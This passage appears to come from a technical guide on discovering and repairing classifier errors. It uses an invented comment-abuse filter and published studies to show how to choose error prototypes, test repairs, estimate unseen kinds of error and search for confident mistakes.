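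The repair helped related groups a little and harmed unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the classifier overfitted to the new images. Ignoring the related groups, the repair would lower overall accuracy unless there were at least one image of a white, sitting teddy bear for every ten unrelated images. This was one repair of one group, so the side effects could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere.

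A broader experiment had better results. Chen and colleagues added about 500 images chosen from the classifier's weakest groups and compared this with adding the same number of random images. They used separate data to find the groups, choose the new images and test the classifier. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% with the targeted images and to 81.7% with the random ones. Well over half of the improvement therefore came from having more data, which a comparison without the random images would not have shown.

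### Removing a cue

If a classifier's features have names or pictures that people can inspect, developers can try to delete a misleading feature directly. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested this on a prototype network and a concept bottleneck model. Six users marked features that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as a beach in a photograph of a bird. The table shows accuracy on the group where each model did worst:

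| Worst-group accuracy | Prototype network, land and water birds | Concept model, land and water birds | Prototype network, MetaShift | Concept model, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Features removed | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 53.3% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | – | 52.4% | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

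Removal alone hurt the concept model badly, perhaps because it had only 10 to 30 features and depended heavily on backgrounds. The prototype network had 100 to 200, so it could lose some with less harm. Ordinary retraining often brought the problem back. After users removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake" from the concept model, retraining gave it "water" and "bamboo" instead, because the training photographs still linked each kind of bird to a background.

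ProtoPDebug, an earlier method for editing prototype networks, collects image patches that show an unwanted prototype and penalises the network for responding to them. It gave no improvement here. Enouen and Galhotra also mention a 2025 method by Donnelly and colleagues that edits such networks without retraining, but can draw replacement prototypes only from randomly selected patches.

CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, changes the training data as well. It scores every training example on the unwanted features, then weights the examples so that those features are no longer associated with the class. Suppose the invented filter's training set has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are abusive. Medical terms appear in 800 comments, half of them abusive. If medical terms were unrelated to abuse, only 80 of the 800 would be abusive and 720 would be harmless. The method would give the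 abusive ones a weight of 80/400, or 0.2, and the harmless ones a weight of 720/400, or 1.8. For images, it also blends unwanted backgrounds into examples with low weights, so a water bird might appear with bamboo.

CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy in all four cases, but its results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points on the concept model's bird photographs. The method can also lower average accuracy. In a test on photographs of faces, with a language model choosing the unwanted features, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3% while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Reweighting could similarly make the abuse filter flag fewer medical questions but miss more insults that use medical terms.

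These repairs also depend on people recognising a bad cue. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 713 people to check and, where needed, correct a box showing where a fictitious classifier had found a face in a blurred photograph. The corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether the classifier's mistakes came early or late. But nearly everyone can recognise a face, while deciding whether a word is a fair sign of abuse is harder and may need someone from the community that uses it.

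### Choosing what to repair first

To compare possible repairs, developers can calculate the best result that each could achieve. The table assumes that a repair removes every error of one kind from the invented test set and causes no new ones:

| Errors removed (invented filter) | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.7% | 84% |
| Quoting someone else's abuse | 120 | 84.8% | 84% |
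| Friendly swearing | 90 | 82.4% | 84% |
| Medical terms | 30 | 77.8% | 84% |
| Coded insults | 70 | 77.1% | 91% |
| Sarcasm | 50 | 76.7% | 89% |
| Minority dialect | 10 | 75.9% | 85% |

By these figures, false positives with quoted abuse should be corrected first and those with medical terms last. The order is the same on the live site, where only 1% of comments are abusive. Removing the false positives with quoted abuse would raise precision there from 22% to 34%, while removing those with medical terms would raise it to only 24%.

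However, precision counts every false positive equally. Someone who asks about a symptom has a three in four chance of being flagged, and may lose the answer they needed. If the platform judged wrongly hiding a medical question to be more than four times as harmful as wrongly hiding a quotation, medical terms should come first, even though there are only 30 medical errors and 120 quotation errors. Minority dialect could also move up the list, since the filter misses half the abuse written in it and the people who read that dialect bear most of the harm.

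The likely success of a repair matters too. Correcting a batch of mislabelled quotations may take a few days, whereas a fix for coded insults may not last because the insults keep changing. The filter already handles most friendly swearing correctly, so a clumsy repair could introduce more errors than it removes, even though the table makes this group look like a good target.

### How a repair can seem better than it is

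New training examples for a group of errors should come from a pool separate from the prototypes and vary in everything except the feature that defines the group. If developers simply added the prototypes to the training data, the filter could memorise those few comments and score perfectly when tested on them, yet still fail on others like them.

Testing on the old errors is misleading even if none of them went into the training data. Retraining always changes some decisions, if only because it involves random choices. On the 120 quotations the old filter got wrong, any changed decision is a correction, so the new filter will almost certainly look better. New errors can appear only among the 180 it got right.

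A small drop in accuracy elsewhere can cancel a large gain in the repaired group. If retraining cut the false positives on quoted abuse from 120 to 40 but raised the error rate on the other 8,700 harmless comments by one percentage point, it would remove 80 errors and add 87.

Retraining can also lower all the filter's scores slightly, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. False positives then fall even if the filter has learned nothing about quotations. To check for this, developers can raise the old filter's threshold until both filters have the same recall, then compare their false positives.

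### Testing after each repair

A sound test needs some preparation before the repair begins:

1. Divide the labelled comments into one set for finding errors, one for choosing new training examples and one for the final test. Keep near-duplicates in the same set.
2. Write down which group the repair should improve and how much harm to other groups would be acceptable.
3. Make one kind of change at a time. Retrain several times with different random starting points, and train a control version with the same number of randomly chosen new comments.
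4. Run the old, control and repaired filters on the final test set. Measure the error rates for the repaired group, each of the other known groups and all comments together. Include comments that resemble the repaired group but belong to the other class, such as abusive comments that quote a threat approvingly.
5. Count the decisions that became right and those that became wrong.
6. Collect the repaired filter's errors and choose new prototypes from them.

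Suppose the final test set contains 200 harmless quotations. The old filter flags 80 of them and the repaired filter flags 40, so the error rate on these quotations fell by 20 percentage points. If the repair corrected 50 decisions and introduced 10 new errors, the 95% interval for that drop is about 13 to 27 points. Comparing the filters on the same comments gives a narrower interval than testing each on its own sample. The ten new errors are also worth examining, because they may have something in common.

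After a repair, developers can't keep using the old prototypes without checking them, even for groups they didn't try to repair. If the repair removed all the false positives with quoted abuse and changed nothing else, friendly swearing would grow from a third of the false positives to 60% of those remaining. Retraining usually shifts other decisions too, so developers should measure the group error rates again before they keep a prototype or add one. They also need to update moderators' training, because a moderator who still distrusts every flag on quoted abuse would now overrule the filter when it is right.

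Once developers use the final test set to choose new prototypes or plan the next repair, it becomes discovery data, so they need freshly labelled comments for the next round's final test.

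## What a small set of prototypes misses and how to measure it

Moderators who have studied a few error prototypes may take them for a complete list of the filter's weaknesses. A short list always leaves something out, for up to four reasons:

| What the prototypes miss | Example from the invented filter | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the list that no prototype represents | Medical questions, if the only prototypes are a quotation and a friendly insult | Read the errors that the prototypes don't cover |
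| Kinds of error too rare to appear in the sample | Chess commentary such as "White attacks and Black collapses" | Label more comments, or search for such errors deliberately |
| Kinds that appear only after conditions change | Abuse in a code word that nobody used when the developers built the test set | Keep labelling new comments |
| Scattered errors with no common pattern | The 30 scattered false positives | Count them, since no prototype can represent them |

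### Collected errors that no prototype represents

Suppose the developers keep two prototypes of false positives, one for quoted abuse and one for friendly swearing. These two kinds make up 210 of the 270 false positives, a coverage of 78%, but the prototypes omit medical terms, the group with the highest error rate.

| Kinds with a prototype (invented filter) | Coverage of false positives | Highest group error rate left out |
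|---|---|---|
| Quoted abuse | 44% | 75% (medical terms) |
| Quoted abuse, friendly swearing | 78% | 75% (medical terms) |
| Quoted abuse, medical terms | 56% | 10% (friendly swearing) |
| All three | 89% | 0.4% (everything else) |

The third row is a better list of warnings than the second, because typical errors are not always likely ones. Developers who looked only at coverage would prefer the second row, so reporting both columns helps them compare the two lists.

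Picking prototypes at random is no safer. Each draw from the 270 false positives has a 240/270 chance of missing medical terms, so the chance that ten draws all miss them is (240/270)¹⁰, or about 31% (30% if no error is drawn twice). Developers would need 26 draws to bring that chance below 5%. Ten random false negatives would omit the minority dialect about half the time.

Developers can search much more efficiently by drawing at random from the errors that the existing prototypes don't cover. Prototypes for quoted abuse and friendly swearing leave 60 false positives uncovered, half of which involve medical terms. Ten random draws from those 60 would miss medical terms less than once in 1,000 tries. This assumes that the developers can tell which errors a prototype covers, which is easy with the distinct kinds of error invented for this example but harder with real comments.

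### Kinds too rare for the sample

Reading the list more carefully can't reveal a kind of error that isn't on it. Suppose one in 20,000 harmless comments is chess commentary, and the filter wrongly flags 75% of it. On average, the test set's 9,000 harmless comments would include 0.45 chess comments, 0.34 of them wrongly flagged. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the probability that a type making up one in K of a population stays unseen after n draws as (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/K). Wrongly flagged chess comments make up 0.75 in 20,000, or one in 26,667, so the chance that the test set contains none is e^(−9,000/26,667), about 71%. The chance that it contains at least two, the minimum for noticing a pattern, is below 5%.

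On a website that received a million harmless comments a day, the filter would make nearly 40 of these errors each day. The developers would have to label about 80,000 harmless comments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The calculation assumes that the two rates are known and that each test comment was drawn independently at random from the site. Chess comments tend to appear in the same threads, so if the developers had sampled whole threads, the chance of missing all the chess comments would be higher than 71%.

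#### What zero errors can rule out

Developers don't normally know such rates, but they can estimate an upper limit if they search the test set for a kind of error that worries them and find none. If that error occurs at a rate p per harmless comment, the chance of seeing none in the test set's 9,000 harmless comments is (1 − p)⁹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/9,000. Finding none is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 3,000 at 95% confidence, or about 333 wrong flags per million harmless comments. For false negatives, the limit is about 1 in 333, because the test set has only 1,000 abusive comments.

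The limit applies to errors of that kind among all harmless comments. It doesn't limit the error rate within a group. If chess comments are rare, the filter could flag every one it receives and stay well below 1 in 3,000. The calculation also requires that the sample is random, that the developers chose the kind of error before looking at the sample, and that they would have recognised such an error if they had seen one. If they check 20 kinds this way, each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so they shouldn't expect all 20 to hold.

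#### Estimating the share of errors in unseen kinds

We can't check for kinds of error that nobody has thought of, but the errors already on the list give some evidence of how many such errors to expect. Biologists faced the same problem with uncatalogued species. The usual solution, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of errors in the sample to estimate the share of errors that belong to unseen kinds.

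Suppose the developers sort the 30 scattered false positives more finely, and find 18 kinds that appear once and six that appear twice. The estimate is then that 18/270, or about 6.7%, of future false positives will belong to kinds that are not on the list. This works because 18 of the 270 false positives have a kind that doesn't appear among the other 269, so each would have been a new kind to someone who had seen only the rest.

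*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reviews what is known about the accuracy of the Good–Turing estimate. The estimate's average error is at most 2/(n + 1), less than one percentage point for 270 errors. Chance variation is a bigger problem, since a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 11% here. Lee and Böhme also developed a program that searches for a better formula for each sample. The resulting formulas had about 80% of the Good–Turing estimate's mean squared error, which would narrow the interval only slightly. For developers who want a limit rather than an estimate, *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) derives an upper bound on the unseen share that holds with high probability.

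All of these methods assume that past and future errors are independent random draws from the same population. A list built from complaints violates this assumption, as does any other list with verification bias. Duplicates can also lower the estimate, because if one user posts the same odd comment twice, a kind of error that should count as seen once counts as seen twice.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developers sort the errors. It is zero if they put all 30 scattered errors into one kind called "other", because no kind then appears only once, and 11% if they treat each of the 30 as its own kind. A sensible rule is to put two errors in the same kind if a single warning would help moderators with both. Even then, the 6.7% could consist of one unseen kind or fifty, and the estimate doesn't measure how harmful they are.

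### What makes planted failures hard to find

Developers rarely know all of a classifier's weaknesses, so they can't easily tell how many a search has missed. They can count the misses in tests where the weaknesses are planted. Plumb and colleagues generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained 100 networks to detect squares in them. To plant a weakness, they mislabelled all the training images of one kind, such as images with both a square and a circle. Each network had one to three weaknesses. The networks were almost always wrong on the planted kinds and about 99% accurate on other images.

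The discovery methods found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a network had several, and most did worse with narrowly defined ones. False groups also became more common as the number of weaknesses grew. All four methods were less likely to find a weakness if its definition included the square's position in the image. The choice of defining features affected the two methods that used an outside embedding more than the two that used the classifier's own embedding.

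The Spotlight method found almost the same share of weaknesses on average under two different settings, but how well it found broad and narrow ones depended on the setting. A developer who picked a setting by its average score could therefore miss a whole class of weaknesses without noticing.

Weaknesses were much harder to find in real photographs. The weakest method, Barlow, found 43% of the planted weaknesses in the synthetic images but only 9% in photographs, even though the criteria for photographs were looser. Plumb and colleagues also looked at maps of several image datasets and found that known weaknesses often formed a small cluster or an unusual shape that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return.

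Natural weaknesses may be even harder to find than planted ones, because a planted weakness is an almost total failure, while the invented filter still gets 60% of harmless quotations right. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted and natural weaknesses differ in other ways. *GH-ESD* points out that most benchmarks test simple image classification with artificial correlations. Their results therefore give little idea of how many weaknesses a method would miss in a comment filter. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* adds that a benchmark that takes its "true" groups from existing tags can't credit a method for finding a pattern that nobody tagged.

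Developers can run this kind of test on their own procedure. They could train a copy of the filter on data in which harmless comments about cycling are labeled "abusive", and confirm that the copy wrongly flags most of them. A colleague who doesn't know about the change would then choose prototypes from the copy's errors. If none of the prototypes is about cycling, the procedure can miss a weakness of that size. Repeating the test with planted weaknesses of different sizes would show roughly how small a weakness has to be before the procedure misses it.

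### Searching for confident errors

Random sampling finds rare errors slowly, and checking the comments the filter is unsure about finds mostly borderline errors. Finding errors the filter makes with high confidence requires a different kind of search. Researchers in this area often call these errors *unknown unknowns*, because the filter's score doesn't indicate that it might be wrong.

High-confidence errors may be becoming more common in hate-speech filters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared TikTok comment classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on labels from language models. Confidence was above 0.90 for 2% to 14% of the errors with human labels, 11% to 30% with labels from a GPT model, and 21% to 39% with labels from a Qwen model. A platform that sends only low-confidence comments to moderators would miss more of these errors, even if the total number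 stayed the same.

#### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, tested a system for finding web pages with hate speech so that advertisers could avoid them. They estimated that fewer than one page in 1,000 contained any. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, someone checking its results on random pages would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one false negative, and would also find about 1,000 false positives.

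They instead paid online workers to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. The first version failed because workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it flagged, which were far easier to find than hate speech that it missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had separate tasks for false positives and false negatives, and paid up to 50 cents per error, with higher payments for errors the classifier had made with more confidence.

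The hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in the usual check, which sampled equally from each band of scores. For an adult content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an objectionable page was harmless.

The errors the workers found had something in common, since a new model trained on some of them could classify others correctly. But that model did badly on the errors from the usual check, and a model trained on those did badly on the workers' errors. Prototypes drawn from only one of the two sources would have missed most of what the other found.

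#### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. One of their examples is a classifier that has seen only black dogs and only white or brown cats, and so confidently labels a white dog as a cat. The search has two stages:

1. Take all the inputs that the classifier confidently assigned to one class, and divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
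2. Have a person check one input from each group. After that, keep choosing the group with the best record of errors so far, with a bonus for groups that the person has rarely checked.

The second stage is a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The invented filter's developers could look for confident false negatives by applying this method to the comments with the lowest scores. If most of the errors found so far came from a group of comments about food, the method would select more comments from that group for checking.

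The search works only if confident errors cluster and the available features can distinguish the clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, it does no better than a blind search. In their four datasets, the errors were more concentrated in some groups than they would have been in random groups of the same sizes. In three of the datasets, however, the researchers had created the errors by removing whole kinds of example from the training data, which makes clustering likely. The fourth is better evidence because its errors came from training a classifier on reviews of electronics and testing it on reviews of books.

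A search that rewards every error equally has a further drawback for anyone choosing prototypes. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that it kept returning near-identical errors. In a test with photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first five were tabby cats near a cage. They proposed a different objective:

U = Σₓ c(x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error found so far),

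where the sum runs over all the inputs under consideration and c(x) is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for x. A second tabby near a cage adds almost nothing to U, while an error in an unexplored region can add a lot. Averaged over four datasets, their search reached 61% of the value that a similar search could have reached if it had known every error in advance. The earlier search did worse on this measure, which it was not designed to maximise.

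In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) found that checking the least confident predictions gave a higher U than Bansal and Weld's search on 1,000 random samples from each of the same four datasets. Bansal and Weld had found the opposite. Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to the formula for U, which gives a higher score for errors near confident predictions even if the classifier made those errors with low confidence. A high U is therefore not good evidence that a search has found the errors that would surprise moderators most.

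#### Combining people and algorithms

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave online workers simple rules that approximated a classifier's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a text containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. If the review shown really was positive, the worker tried to rewrite it as a negative one that still satisfied the rule. On three datasets, the value of this method, defined as errors found minus the cost of the work, was 32% to 69% higher than that of the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Vandenhof and Law had removed part of the training data to make sure there were errors to find, so the gain could differ for an ordinary classifier.

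For the invented filter, a rule might be that a comment containing "kill" and "you" is abusive. A worker could contradict it with "these stairs will kill you". Such comments can reveal weaknesses that no held-out set would reveal, although some may be so unusual that no real user would write them.

Some recent work also tries to name the new kinds of error. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) describes a system that learns from known types of error in chatbot conversations, groups conversations that seem to contain unknown types, and writes a definition of each new type. The system needs conversations in which the new errors occur, so developers would have to combine it with one of the searches above to find kinds missing from their data.

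A deliberate search for errors can't show how common each kind is. The 27% in the hate-speech test is the success rate of people who were trying to find errors, and the filter's error rate on ordinary pages could be far lower. Developers should treat each new kind of error as a candidate and measure its group error rate on fresh comments. They should also leave errors found this way out of the coverage and Good–Turing calculations, which need random samples.

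### When conditions change

A known kind of error can become much more common without any change in the filter. If an epidemic led to ten times as many harmless comments with medical terms and nothing else changed, these comments would cause 300 false positives instead of 30. The total would rise from 270 to 540, and medical comments would go from the smallest group of false positives to the largest. A list with prototypes only for quoted abuse and friendly swearing would then miss 61% of the false positives, up from 22%.

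New topics can lead to new kinds of error, as when a classifier for electronics reviews is used on book reviews. The three calculations for unseen kinds of error don't account for this, because they all assume that future comments resemble the test set.

People who try to evade the filter break that assumption on purpose. When the filter blocks an abusive comment, its author can rephrase it and try again. The filter misses 16% of abusive comments in the test set. If each attempt had the same chance of getting through, someone who tried up to five times would have a 58% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.84⁵). Real evaders could do better by learning from each failure.

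Past false negatives show what got past the filter at the time. Suppose the developers retrain the filter to catch all 70 of the coded insults it used to miss, which raises recall on the old test set from 84% to 91%. The people who used those insults then switch to new words. Recall on the site falls again, but recall on the old test set stays at 91% because the set contains none of the new words. Moderators who relied on the old prototypes would now look for wording that the filter catches reliably and that hardly anyone uses.

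*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on attacks against machine learning, describes a basic limit on developers, who can model only the attacks they already have some idea of. They can learn of new attacks sooner by paying people to evade the filter before real abusers do, as Attenberg and colleagues did. They can also date every false negative and track what share of each month's misses resemble an existing prototype. If the share falls from 80% to 50%, the list of prototypes is out of date, even if the total number of misses hasn't changed.

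Both need a steady supply of labels for unflagged comments. Publishing prototypes of false negatives would also be unwise because, as Bansal and Weld note, knowledge of a classifier's confident errors is useful to attackers. Publishing prototypes of false positives is less risky, since few people want their comments flagged.

### Scattered errors

The invented filter makes 30 scattered false positives (11% of its false positives) and 30 scattered false negatives (19% of its false negatives). No set of prototypes can warn people about these without also making them doubt thousands of correct decisions. With real models, the share of errors outside any useful warning can be much larger. GPT-4o met the threshold set by Stringham and colleagues on only one group of mathematics problems. That group covered 11% of the model's errors, so someone who learned the warning perfectly would be unprepared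 for the other 89%.

Some confident errors are expected. Maurer and Bennette point out that a classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong about 35% of the time, so errors at that rate show only that its confidence is accurate. Suppose the invented filter gives each of 100 comments a 90% probability of being abusive. About ten should be harmless, and if 30 were, the filter would be overconfident. Even if only ten were harmless, they would be worth examining because they may be concentrated in one group. If eight of the ten involved medical terms, and only nine of the 100 comments did, the filter would be badly overconfident about comments with medical terms and slightly underconfident about the rest.

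Errors that seem scattered may have a pattern that nobody has found yet. Stringham and colleagues note that if no group passes their method's threshold, the available labels may not match the model's weaknesses. For example, harmless comments flagged for no apparent reason might turn out to be translations, or replies to one particular user.

The opposite mistake is to see a pattern in noise. Konforti and colleagues note that some of the groups their method finds are noise, and they rank groups partly to move these down the list. The ranking multiplies each group's score by 1 − e^(−N/τ), where N is the group's effective size and τ is a setting. With τ = 30, a group of 30 errors would keep 63% of its score and a group of 10 only 28%. This helps keep people from treating a few unrelated mistakes as a pattern, but it would also move the minority-dialect group, a real weakness with ten errors,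 towards the bottom of the list. Small groups need to be checked on a fresh sample of comments before anyone promotes or dismisses them.

### Five checks on a list of prototypes

Developers can do the first check below only with new labelled comments. The others use the errors they already have.

Prototypes cover the errors they were chosen from better than they cover new ones, so developers should measure coverage on new errors collected by random sampling. They can plot a coverage curve by calculating what share of these errors the first prototype covers, then the first two, and so on. Suppose a list with all three kinds of false positive covers 89% of the old errors but only 80 of 100 new ones. The 95% interval for the new figure is 71% to 87%, so the list probably covers less than 89% of new errors. A longer list would help if the curve is still rising steeply at the last prototype, but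 more prototypes of the same kinds won't help if it has flattened at 80%.

People, ideally moderators who haven't seen the embedding distances, should decide whether a prototype covers a new error. Using a distance limit is quicker, but a loose one can raise measured coverage to 100% by counting comments as covered when they have little in common with the prototype.

**Repeated selection.** The developers can draw 270 false positives at random from the list, allowing repeats, choose prototypes from that sample, and repeat this 100 times. A kind of false positive that gets a prototype in 95 runs is selected reliably, while for one that gets a prototype in only 40, selection in any given run depends largely on chance. The developers should also vary the number of prototypes and the method's other settings, because settings mattered so much with planted failures. Friendly swearing would probably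 get a prototype in nearly every run, so a stable prototype isn't necessarily a useful warning.

Errors that lie close to a prototype in one embedding but far from every prototype in another are worth reading first. One embedding should come from the classifier and the other from a general model, because in the tests with planted failures, the two missed different ones.

If several of the ten strongest criticisms are of the same kind, that kind may deserve a prototype. If all ten seem unrelated, the remaining errors may be scattered. But if the selection method penalises criticisms for resembling each other, they will look more varied than the errors they come from.

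Criticisms are extreme cases by design, so developers should also read a random sample of the remainder, the errors that no prototype covers. In the example with 100 new errors, the remainder is 20, few enough to read in full. If the remainder is larger, a random sample of 30 is a reasonable start. If none of the 30 is of a particular kind, developers can be 95% confident that this kind makes up no more than about 10% of the remainder, or about 2% of all errors when the remainder is a fifth of them.
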